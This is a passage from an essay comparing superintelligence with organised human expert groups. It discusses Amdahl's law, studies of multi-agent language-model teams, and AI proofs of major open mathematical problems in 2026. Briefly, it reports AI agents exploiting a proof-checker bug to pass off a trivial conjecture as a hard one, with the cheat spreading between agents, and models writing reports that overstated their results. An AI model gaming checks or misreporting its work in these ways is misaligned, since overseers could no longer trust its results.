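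People can also get stuck returning to the same idea. Suppose p starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of its value after each failure. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of success is just under 10 percent, whereas it would approach 100 percent if the attempts were independent and p stayed at 1 percent.

The results for language models therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on what people could achieve with more time. They apply best to many people trying the same methods separately. A closer comparison would let the weaker model study its earlier failures, as current AI agents often do, and measure whether its disadvantage still grew as the problems got harder.

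## Ten thousand experts working for ten years

People who share what they learn can achieve more than the same number of people working separately, so a fair comparison sets a superintelligence against an organised group. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must do this on virtually every kind of task, and it should also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

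### What the benchmark measures

A group of ten thousand experts is comparable in size to a whole research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues let the humans use whichever works best, the most able individual or a team of the ideal size, recruited from anywhere in the world, so a machine can't pass by beating a badly chosen team.

Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years and 2010 technology would not be enough to build a superintelligence, so fixing the date and the size of the group also rules out indirect reach. Their judgment is plausible but not certain. Real researchers got from the technology of 2010 to the AI models of 2026 in sixteen years, though they had much better chips by the end.

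Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. This is a higher standard, possibly much higher, because people who use AI themselves might still have something to add long after the machine had met the first definition. Genewein and colleagues prefer the first, partly because the second could wrongly suggest that people would no longer matter. Someone would still have to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

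Neither definition settles whether a superintelligence differs from people only in speed. A machine that always did in one year what the experts do in ten could pass the first benchmark, and the only-speed claim would be true of it with k = 10. Similarly, a person adds nothing to a calculator's arithmetic but could do the same sums by hand, more slowly. The first benchmark does provide a definite group of humans to compare the machine with. Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work, and how much more they achieve than one person depends on what the extra people contribute.

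### Finding the best person

The larger a group is, the more able its best member is likely to be. If ability follows a normal distribution, we can calculate how far above average the best of n randomly chosen people should be.

| People | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

Going from ten thousand people to the whole world multiplies the number of candidates by 800,000 but raises the expected best by only 2.5 standard deviations. That would be about 38 points on an IQ scale, although no test is reliable so far from the average. Raising it by one more standard deviation would take about a thousand times the world's population. Very high values are so rare in a normal distribution that the expected best grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

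However, standard deviations of ability don't measure achievement, and a modest difference in a mind can evidently make a large difference to what it produces. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann, by reputation the smartest person who ever lived, was far more than twice as productive as an average person without having a brain even twice as large. Selection may therefore raise achievement more than the table suggests, but it can only find minds that already exist in the human population, and a machine need not resemble any of them.

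### Amdahl's law

A larger group can also divide the work. The limit on this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, give it in this form:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here s is the number of workers and p is the share of the task they can do at the same time. They have to do the rest in sequence, as when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another. If 5 percent of the task is sequential, the speed-up never exceeds 20.

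| Workers | Speed-up if 5 percent is sequential |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 |

If 5% of a task has to be done in sequence, ten thousand experts would do in ten years about what one expert could do in 200, even though they would have 100,000 years of working time between them. The first hundred experts would provide most of the gain. If half the task is sequential, no group can work more than twice as fast as one person. A single mind that ran ten thousand times faster would avoid this limit because it would speed up the sequential steps too.

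Amdahl's law leaves out the time people spend communicating, so it can overestimate how much a large group speeds up work. Ten thousand people form about 50 million pairs. If everyone reports to one coordinator instead, there are only 9,999 links, but the coordinator can't keep up. The law also assumes a task of fixed size, which can make it underestimate the benefit of adding people. A larger group can choose a larger task, such as testing a million chemicals instead of a thousand, and the sequential part may then be a smaller share of the whole. Whether the task stays fixed or grows, these calculations measure how soon a group finishes and assume that one person could eventually do the whole job.

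### What a group can do that no member can

Groups can often do things that no individual could. Genewein and colleagues note that a research institution can solve interdisciplinary problems that would defeat any single polymath. They add that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant textbook. Probably no one person knows how to make a modern computer chip from raw materials. The industry can make one because its knowledge accumulates and thousands of specialists each understand part of the process.

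Pooling knowledge can greatly increase a group's chance of solving a problem. Suppose a problem requires five separate ideas, and each expert has a 1 percent chance of having any given one. The chance that a particular expert has all five is one in ten billion. If ten thousand experts work separately, the chance that any of them can solve the problem is one in a million. If they pool their ideas, the group is almost certain to have all five.

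Pooling works this well only if the experts differ and someone recognises which ideas belong together. People who learned from the same textbooks tend to lack the same ideas. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard statistical formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's answers is only 0.1, ten thousand people are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more makes almost no difference. This applies to people answering the same question, as in a vote, so it doesn't limit the gains from giving them different jobs. But it does show why ten thousand similar experts may all miss the same thing.

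### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against the World Team, a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young players published recommendations for each of the team's moves, and the team then had 18 hours to discuss them and vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The crowd lost, but it played far better than most of its members could have alone. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Voting alone was not enough, since the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. One difference was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst who collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of possible moves. Stronger players began sending her their ideas. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd chose her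 recommendation every time.

Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's game against the crowd in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* when discussing how human problem-solving grows with numbers, and he expects machines to scale more efficiently. One game is weak evidence for this. Kasparov moved first and had his own advisers, while the crowd had chess programs and debated its plans on a public forum. Krush's role suggests that a group's results depend heavily on how well it combines ideas, which could improve without any member becoming a better player.

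### Small teams and large ones

Mathematicians tried something similar in the first of the Polymath projects. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers wrote a blog post inviting anyone to contribute partial ideas toward a new proof of a known theorem in combinatorics. More than 40 people took part, and within about seven weeks they had the essentials of a proof.

A later Polymath project dealt with the gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by the same number, which is below 70 million. The Polymath group reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard then used a different method to reach 600, and by April 2014 another Polymath group had reduced that to 246. Both times, an individual made the breakthrough and a group quickly improved the result. The improvements suited a group because different people could work on separate parts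 of the argument.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) found a similar pattern in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on, which suggests it had replaced that work as a starting point. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so differences between the people who join each kind of team don't explain most of it.

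This doesn't mean large teams achieve less. A huge experiment that confirms an old prediction would score as developing existing ideas, but three people could not have run it. The finding may mean that ten thousand experts should spend much of their ten years in small teams pursuing different ideas, then work together on the ones that succeed. The benchmark permits this, since it lets the humans organize themselves in the best way they can.

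### Why research needs more and more people

Results have not grown in proportion to the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose findings Genewein and colleagues summarise, found that each researcher's output typically falls as a field matures. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the number required grew 18-fold again over another such period, it would be 324 times the early-1970s number. A group of fixed size would make slower and slower progress.

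This has at least two explanations. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the organisation of science. Researchers can read only so many papers, so a larger field doesn't notice proportionally more discoveries. Another commenter, who had worked on the material graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first prize-winning experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but later ones required stacking extremely thin sheets with great precision. The first explanation seems to imply that science would progress as fast if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which this commenter doubted.

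If research productivity is falling because problems are getting harder, they may get harder for a superintelligence at the same rate, and its lead over people could remain a fixed factor. If productivity is falling because people can't absorb one another's results, a machine that could read and connect everything would gain a larger advantage as the literature grew. We can't tell from falling productivity alone which explanation is right, and both probably contribute.

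Genewein and colleagues think AI could offset the decline by increasing the number of researchers much faster than universities can. At their estimated growth in effective computing power, the same budget could pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little over a year, though experiments would still take time.

### Which tasks gain from more AI agents

It therefore matters whether extra artificial researchers would help one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small groups in 260 configurations, across six kinds of task and models from three companies. Some groups had a coordinator, some discussed the task as equals, and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

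| Task | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On average, using a group of agents lowered the success rate by 0.3 percent. Financial analysis gained the most because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A group with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

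Groups also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, since there was less to gain and coordination still took effort. But Kim and colleagues gave the groups and the single agents the same total amount of computing, so they were testing whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of effort. Genewein and colleagues are interested in what happens when the amount of effort grows as well.

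Mieczkowski and colleagues measured time instead of success. Teams of up to five agents completed 20 programming jobs, which depended on one another to varying degrees. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most when the jobs were independent. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36. When the agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88, which is slower than a single agent. They overwrote one another's files, started jobs before the necessary parts were ready, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. Even with jobs assigned in advance, teams working on mostly sequential tasks used nearly six times as many tokens as one agent for a speed-up of only 1.13.

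### Why copies add so little

Larger groups have had similar problems. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance often rises with the number of agents up to a point, then falls. One Llama model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27 percent as the number of agents went from one to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists causes proposed in earlier studies: repeated output, too little diversity and rising coordination overhead.

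Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the lack of diversity among copies of the same model. They had up to 30 copies answer hard multiple-choice questions and then discuss their answers. Thirty copies were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent agents, largely because they had agreed almost completely before the discussion began. On mathematics problems with open answers, 30 copies were equivalent to about six agents when they worked without seeing one another's answers, but fewer than two after a discussion. Mixing different models was the only change they tried that raised the limit on how many independent agents a group could match. Most of the models were small, but any set of identical copies is likely to share many blind spots.

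A team of different models can do worse than its best member, however. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026), four models discussed each question and answered by majority vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6 and 41 percent below their best member. They still fell short when told which member was the expert, because they compromised between the expert's view and the others'. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Because the AI teams compromised, though, a member instructed to sabotage them did little damage.

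These failures may not last. The models had mostly learned to help a single user, and developers could train away their tendency to agree with everyone. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents shared discoveries quickly. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to many of the others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Agents could also spread good ideas this way, if the group could reliably tell them from cheats.

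### Superintelligence without a genius

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could become superintelligent even if individual systems stopped improving at about the human level. Millions or billions of them, each running much faster than a person, could divide up problems as companies and research fields do. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this would work for most problems or only for a narrow range.

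If the systems learn to coordinate, they could easily surpass the benchmark on many tasks. Suppose a million agents each match a human expert but think 100 times faster. On a task that is 5 percent sequential, they would finish about 100 times sooner than the ten thousand human experts. Nearly all of this advantage comes from each agent's speed, because the extra 990,000 agents only raise the speed-up under Amdahl's law from 19.96 to just under 20.

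The example assumes that each agent is an expert, but Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the median person. The best of a million people should be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, while a million copies of one median-level system would all have the same ability. The group would need another way to produce experts, perhaps by training different copies in different fields.

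Even a group that passed the benchmark might not achieve anything that people never could. If a human expert replaced each of the million agents, doing the same work and sending the same messages, the people would get the same results but take 100 times as long. The only-speed claim would therefore be true of this group.

Replacing the agents with people fails if the agents can do something that people can't. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can copy a trained specialist, memories included, and share what they have learned at high bandwidth, as Vinge predicted. A coordinator could also read reports from every member, which might make layers of management unnecessary. Some of these advantages only save time, but others might change what the group can discover. For example, a problem might require one mind to know ten fields well enough to notice a connection between them.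 Ten human specialists might never notice it, because none would know which detail to mention to the others. But a system that had mastered all ten fields, or a coordinator that could absorb a million reports, would no longer be a human-level mind, so the group's extra depth would come at least partly from its members' abilities rather than their number.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that even if AI systems trained on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts, a large collective of them might still be superintelligent. That could be true for problems that require only concepts people already have. But in the example of the five ideas, if there is one idea that no member has or can form, the group has no chance of success, however large it is.

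## The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to study whether AI can have ideas that people lack, because a computer can check a proof that nobody yet understands. There were few examples to study before 2026. Between May and December of that year, AI models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous one.

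These models are not superintelligences, because they still do worse than people at many other kinds of work. But if even these models had found results that no human effort would reach, we would already know that a superintelligence could achieve more in mathematics than humans ever could.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives 38,263 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all these points, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the error can never be much larger than the square root of the number up to which the primes are counted. For primes below a trillion, the error could be at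 most about 1.1 million.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, whose timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks. The starting point was a result that OpenAI published on October 6.

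The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov proved a limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

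Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge found a simplified setting where combining two ideas avoided this obstacle, and he identified the corresponding situation in the original problem. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him. It suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to a million, the chain would be about a thousand lifts long. Alpöge expected this step to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

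He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, but no ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

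### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams. Finding the best division is very hard for a large class, but a known method quickly finds one that separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division. For decades, nobody could find a quick method with a better guarantee.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, explains why. It concerns puzzles in which one must colour every point in a network, and the colour at one end of a link determines the colour required at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, one can find it easily by trying each colour at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard once a few links may fail. With enough colours, he proposed, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles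 where 99 percent of the links can hold from those where at most 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If he is right, improving on 87.8 percent for the two teams is NP-hard too, and the best known methods for many similar problems are also the best possible.

OpenAI released a proof on October 6, along with solutions to hundreds of other problems. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In messages he quotes, she wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" with a crazy recursive construction, and called it "some alien craziness".

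A code here is a way of writing a message with so much repetition that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The best known one in this field, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. With ten possible messages, each becomes a string of 1,024 bits. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither the long code nor its shorter relative. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

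The theorem also means that no superintelligence running on an ordinary computer will have a fast method that always beats 87.8 percent, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation moves nothing out of it. The rotation is an example of a bounded linear operator, a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling, and stretches nothing by more than some fixed factor. The invariant subspace problem is whether every such operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that physicists use in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

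On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

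Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed such operators in other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so mathematicians already knew the answer might be no. But for another four decades, nobody found a construction that works in Hilbert space.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

The pseudonymous analyst djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

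At that pace, 64 of these problems would be solved in a year, 16 times the old record. Fewer than 32 were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or under 0.94 a year, so the new pace is more than 68 times the earlier average.

A fixed speed factor could produce these figures. If mathematicians would have solved the same 32 problems over the next 40 years, machines doing the same work 80 times as fast would finish in six months, and the claim that AI only does the same things faster would be true. But the count would also be 32 if people would have solved 31 of the problems within 40 years and needed a million years for the last. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how hard each problem would have been for people, which a rate doesn't show.

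The rate also depends on effort. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. No human institution has put its best mathematicians on 4,000 open problems at once. Some of the increase may therefore come from attempting so many problems, as in the experiments that gave a weaker model thousands of attempts.

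AI's results do not appear to come mainly from finding counterexamples, where a fast search for a single odd case can be enough. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar share, 78 out of 372, for OpenAI's release.

### New concepts or known methods

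A proof that depends on a new concept would be better evidence of depth than any count of solved problems. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao and adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say how much its ideas will contribute elsewhere.

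Mathematicians' comments so far suggest a new connection more than a new type of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, but apparently nobody had thought of chaining so many lifts together.

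Roman Sauer, one of many mathematicians whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a similar experience with OpenAI's release. His favourite technique, which he had published in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric shape with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. He found it in the solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

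A rough calculation suggests that a machine can have depth even if it only recombines known methods. Suppose mathematics has 1,000 methods, one person masters 100 of them, and a machine masters them all. The table shows the share of possible combinations that use only the person's 100 methods.

| Methods a proof needs | Share of combinations one person could find |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 101 |
| 5 | 1 in 110,000 |
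| 10 | 1 in 15 billion |

Each extra method a problem needs cuts the person's share by a factor of ten or more. So even if the machine never invents anything, its advantage over one person can grow without limit as problems need more methods, provided there are enough methods to combine. A group of specialists could cover all 1,000 methods, but someone would still have to notice which ones to combine.

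Judging by Moshkovitz's description of the new code, the Unique Games proof is the strongest candidate for containing a new concept. Her field had been looking for a suitable code for years, and she did not recognise this one as a variant of anything. But this was one expert's first impression, from messages she wrote on the night of the release, and constructions that look unfamiliar sometimes turn out to be versions of known ones.

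Another of OpenAI's results can be compared exactly with the best human method. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the best method for a signal of n measurements had taken about n log n operations. The October release reduced this very slightly. In November, OpenAI proved that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method in that model can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

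The ratio between the old method and the new one is the square root of log n, ignoring constant factors. That is about 4.5 for a million measurements and about 6.3 for a trillion. The ratio grows without limit, as the growing-gap claim requires, but so slowly that it would hardly matter in practice. It also compares two computational methods, not how long people and machines take to discover one. People can now use the new method, and since it is the best possible in that model, a superintelligence could not improve on it there by more than a constant factor.

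### Proofs that few people can follow

Experts who understand a proof within a week presumably had most of the concepts already, but if they still could not follow it after years of trying, that would suggest the proof is deep. Aaronson wrote in October that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs so far. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that no human could reasonably claim to understand that proof either.

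Much of the difficulty comes from bad writing, however. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and missing explanations, and she had to ask another AI model to piece together a clear statement of one key property from claims all over the paper. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". A person can write an unreadable proof of an easy theorem, so these complaints are poor evidence that the ideas are beyond people.

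Length has the same weakness. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written proof runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said more than 250,000, but later called that figure a joke. Reading the proof at ten pages a day would take over 16 years, about 150 times as long as Alpöge and Claude took to find it. But Alpöge suspected that most of it was unnecessary, and nobody had yet seriously tried to shorten it.

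Humans have also written proofs too long for one reader. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred authors several decades and more than 10,000 pages. Only a few people have understood the whole argument. A 60,000-page proof would be unusually long, but mathematicians could divide it up and work through it.

The five-page counterexample is harder to dismiss. Nobody had found it, although its length can't have been the obstacle and specialists should be able to read it in days or weeks. Even a short proof can be practically impossible to find without the right idea. For claims about what humans could ever achieve, how long people would have needed to find a proof matters more than how long they take to understand it.

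### How hard people had tried

A long record of failed attempts helps estimate how long people would have needed to solve a problem. If n independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/n, since a higher chance would have produced at least one success 95 percent of the time. After a thousand years of failed work, for example, the chance per year is probably below 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, people would still have an even chance of succeeding within a few centuries, and no number of failures can show that the chance is zero.

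In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) lists five of OpenAI's results on percolation, the study of how fluids and other things spread through random networks. He had worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them, and other specialists had presumably tried too. But mathematicians learn from one another's failures, so their attempts aren't independent, and their chance of success might have been rising.

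The number of serious attempts at the Riemann hypothesis is hard to estimate. Many mathematicians avoided a direct attack because they thought it was hopeless. Alpöge had planned since he was a student to wait decades before working on the problem, until he knew all the tools it might need.

Expert forecasts offer another estimate, though a poor one. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. These forecasts were wrong about when people and machines together would succeed, so there is little reason to trust anyone's estimate for people alone.

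Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a competing 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had begun the work 12 years earlier and used no AI, according to the Chinese outlet 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). The draft aims to prove a broader version of the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. According to IANS (2026), Vakil thinks Masullo must resolve them before mathematicians can accept the proof. Masullo regarded the draft as unfinished.

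If he can repair the draft, one person will have reached in a little over 12 years what Alpöge and Claude reached in six weeks. He would have taken roughly 100 times as long, which is an ordinary difference in speed, so the most famous result of the year would not be evidence that a superintelligence could achieve things humans never could. If he can't repair it, the draft will show only that another approach looked promising to a capable mathematician.

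The Riemann result is also an imperfect test of what a machine can do alone, because Alpöge guided the work. According to Torres's summary, Konstantin Kakaes's article in Quanta Magazine contrasts this months-long collaboration with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Unique Games proof and the invariant subspace counterexample are therefore better evidence of what machines can do alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous.

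### Where AI fails

OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

Nobody seems to have compared the failures with what people find hard, though the comparison would make them more informative. A machine that differed from mathematicians only in speed should first solve the problems they would have solved next. If a machine proved the Unique Games Conjecture but failed on hundreds of problems that a good doctoral student could solve in a year, its abilities would differ from ours in more than speed.

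Progress has also varied between fields. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the discovery of software security flaws had risen sharply since the start of the year. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in roughly the first half of 2026.

METR found only that AI had probably sped up mathematics, by an amount that was hard to measure. AI had helped to solve three problems, one of them only partly, from several well-known lists. Six of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, were still open. Within four months OpenAI had solved one of the six, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. Another of the six was the Riemann hypothesis. METR's note is therefore useful mainly as a record of how quickly things changed.

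Third, METR found that the discovery of better algorithms had not clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year from software improvements, as it had since 2013. Its developers credited an AI model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster. METR suggested several explanations, including that companies spend more money on finding security flaws, that they may keep their best algorithms secret, and that some kinds of discovery are harder for language models.

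Two tests by the research group Epoch AI support that last explanation. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked AI models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still fell short of it.

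In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

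This is the best evidence against depth in current AI. A mind that could readily form new concepts should be able to do so outside mathematics, and inventing a training method seems easier than proving the Unique Games Conjecture. Sauer found his own technique in OpenAI's solutions, which is consistent with this, because those solutions also reused existing ideas, though with far better results.

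There are two reasons for caution. The models in Epoch's tests were not the unreleased ones behind the October proofs and the invariant subspace counterexample. More importantly, mathematics gives unusually good feedback. A proof checker can immediately check whether each step is valid, at almost no cost, whereas a training experiment takes time and money and often gives an ambiguous result. The same ability might produce much better results where feedback is good than where it is poor.

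People also struggle without such feedback, so Epoch's results do not show that the models lack an ability that humans have. The models of 2026 solved some problems that people had not, but Epoch's results show that in at least one area people recently found something that the models could not, even with a large budget.

### Concepts, theorems and human brains

The mathematician David Bessis argues that mathematics advances more through concepts than through theorems. On this view, a theorem is valuable largely because the ideas people develop to prove it change how they think about everything else, so counting the theorems that machines have proved misses most of what matters.

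Place-value notation is a good example. Multiplying MCMXLVII by DCCCXXIX is laborious with only Roman numerals, but a child who knows the digits 0 to 9 can do it on half a page. The notation made every later calculation easier, and the benefit grows with the size of the numbers. Unlike a theorem, which settles one question, a good concept can make a whole class of hopeless problems routine, as listening for each switch did with the lock.

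Aaronson's view of the October release is compatible with this. He expects that if mathematicians understood the clever new ideas in all 372 results, they could do many other new things with them. Bessis's argument also suggests that if the new code from the Unique Games proof is a real concept, researchers should be using it within a few years to prove theorems unrelated to unique games. If it never helps with anything else, OpenAI's model solved a very hard problem without adding much to mathematics in Bessis's sense.

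One could object that a machine may have concepts that never appear in its papers. A language model might use an idea thousands of times without naming it. Similarly, AlphaZero played chess using principles that researchers had to extract from its network before grandmasters could learn them. Such an idea would make the machine more capable but not people, and a test based on what people reuse would miss it.

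The mathematical physicist David Ruelle has asked which parts of mathematics are natural for human brains. In *Post-Human Mathematics* (2013), he argues that computers work so differently from brains that, if they became creative, they might produce a very different sort of mathematics. People prefer short statements and break long proofs into lemmas with memorable names because their short-term memory is poor. They also turn problems into geometry whenever they can, since human vision is excellent. A mind with perfect memory and no vision might not work in these ways.

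If Ruelle is right, mathematicians have mainly explored theorems whose proofs suit humans. Others certainly exist, because logicians have shown that no computable formula can use the length of a theorem's statement to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. So however long a proof people can manage, some theorems with statements of modest length have only longer proofs. The same applies to any machine, but a machine that could handle proofs a thousand times longer might prove some theorems that have no proof short enough for people.

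People could still have a computer check such a proof and rely on the theorem, as they now rely on the Riemann hypothesis. With unlimited time, they could also search for the proof by hand. But they might never have a version short enough for one person to understand. Alpöge expects that the Riemann proof is not like this and that others will soon simplify it massively. If mathematicians and machines work on it for years and can't get it below tens of thousands of pages, the Riemann hypothesis will be the first famous theorem that looks natural only to a mind unlike ours.

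## Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

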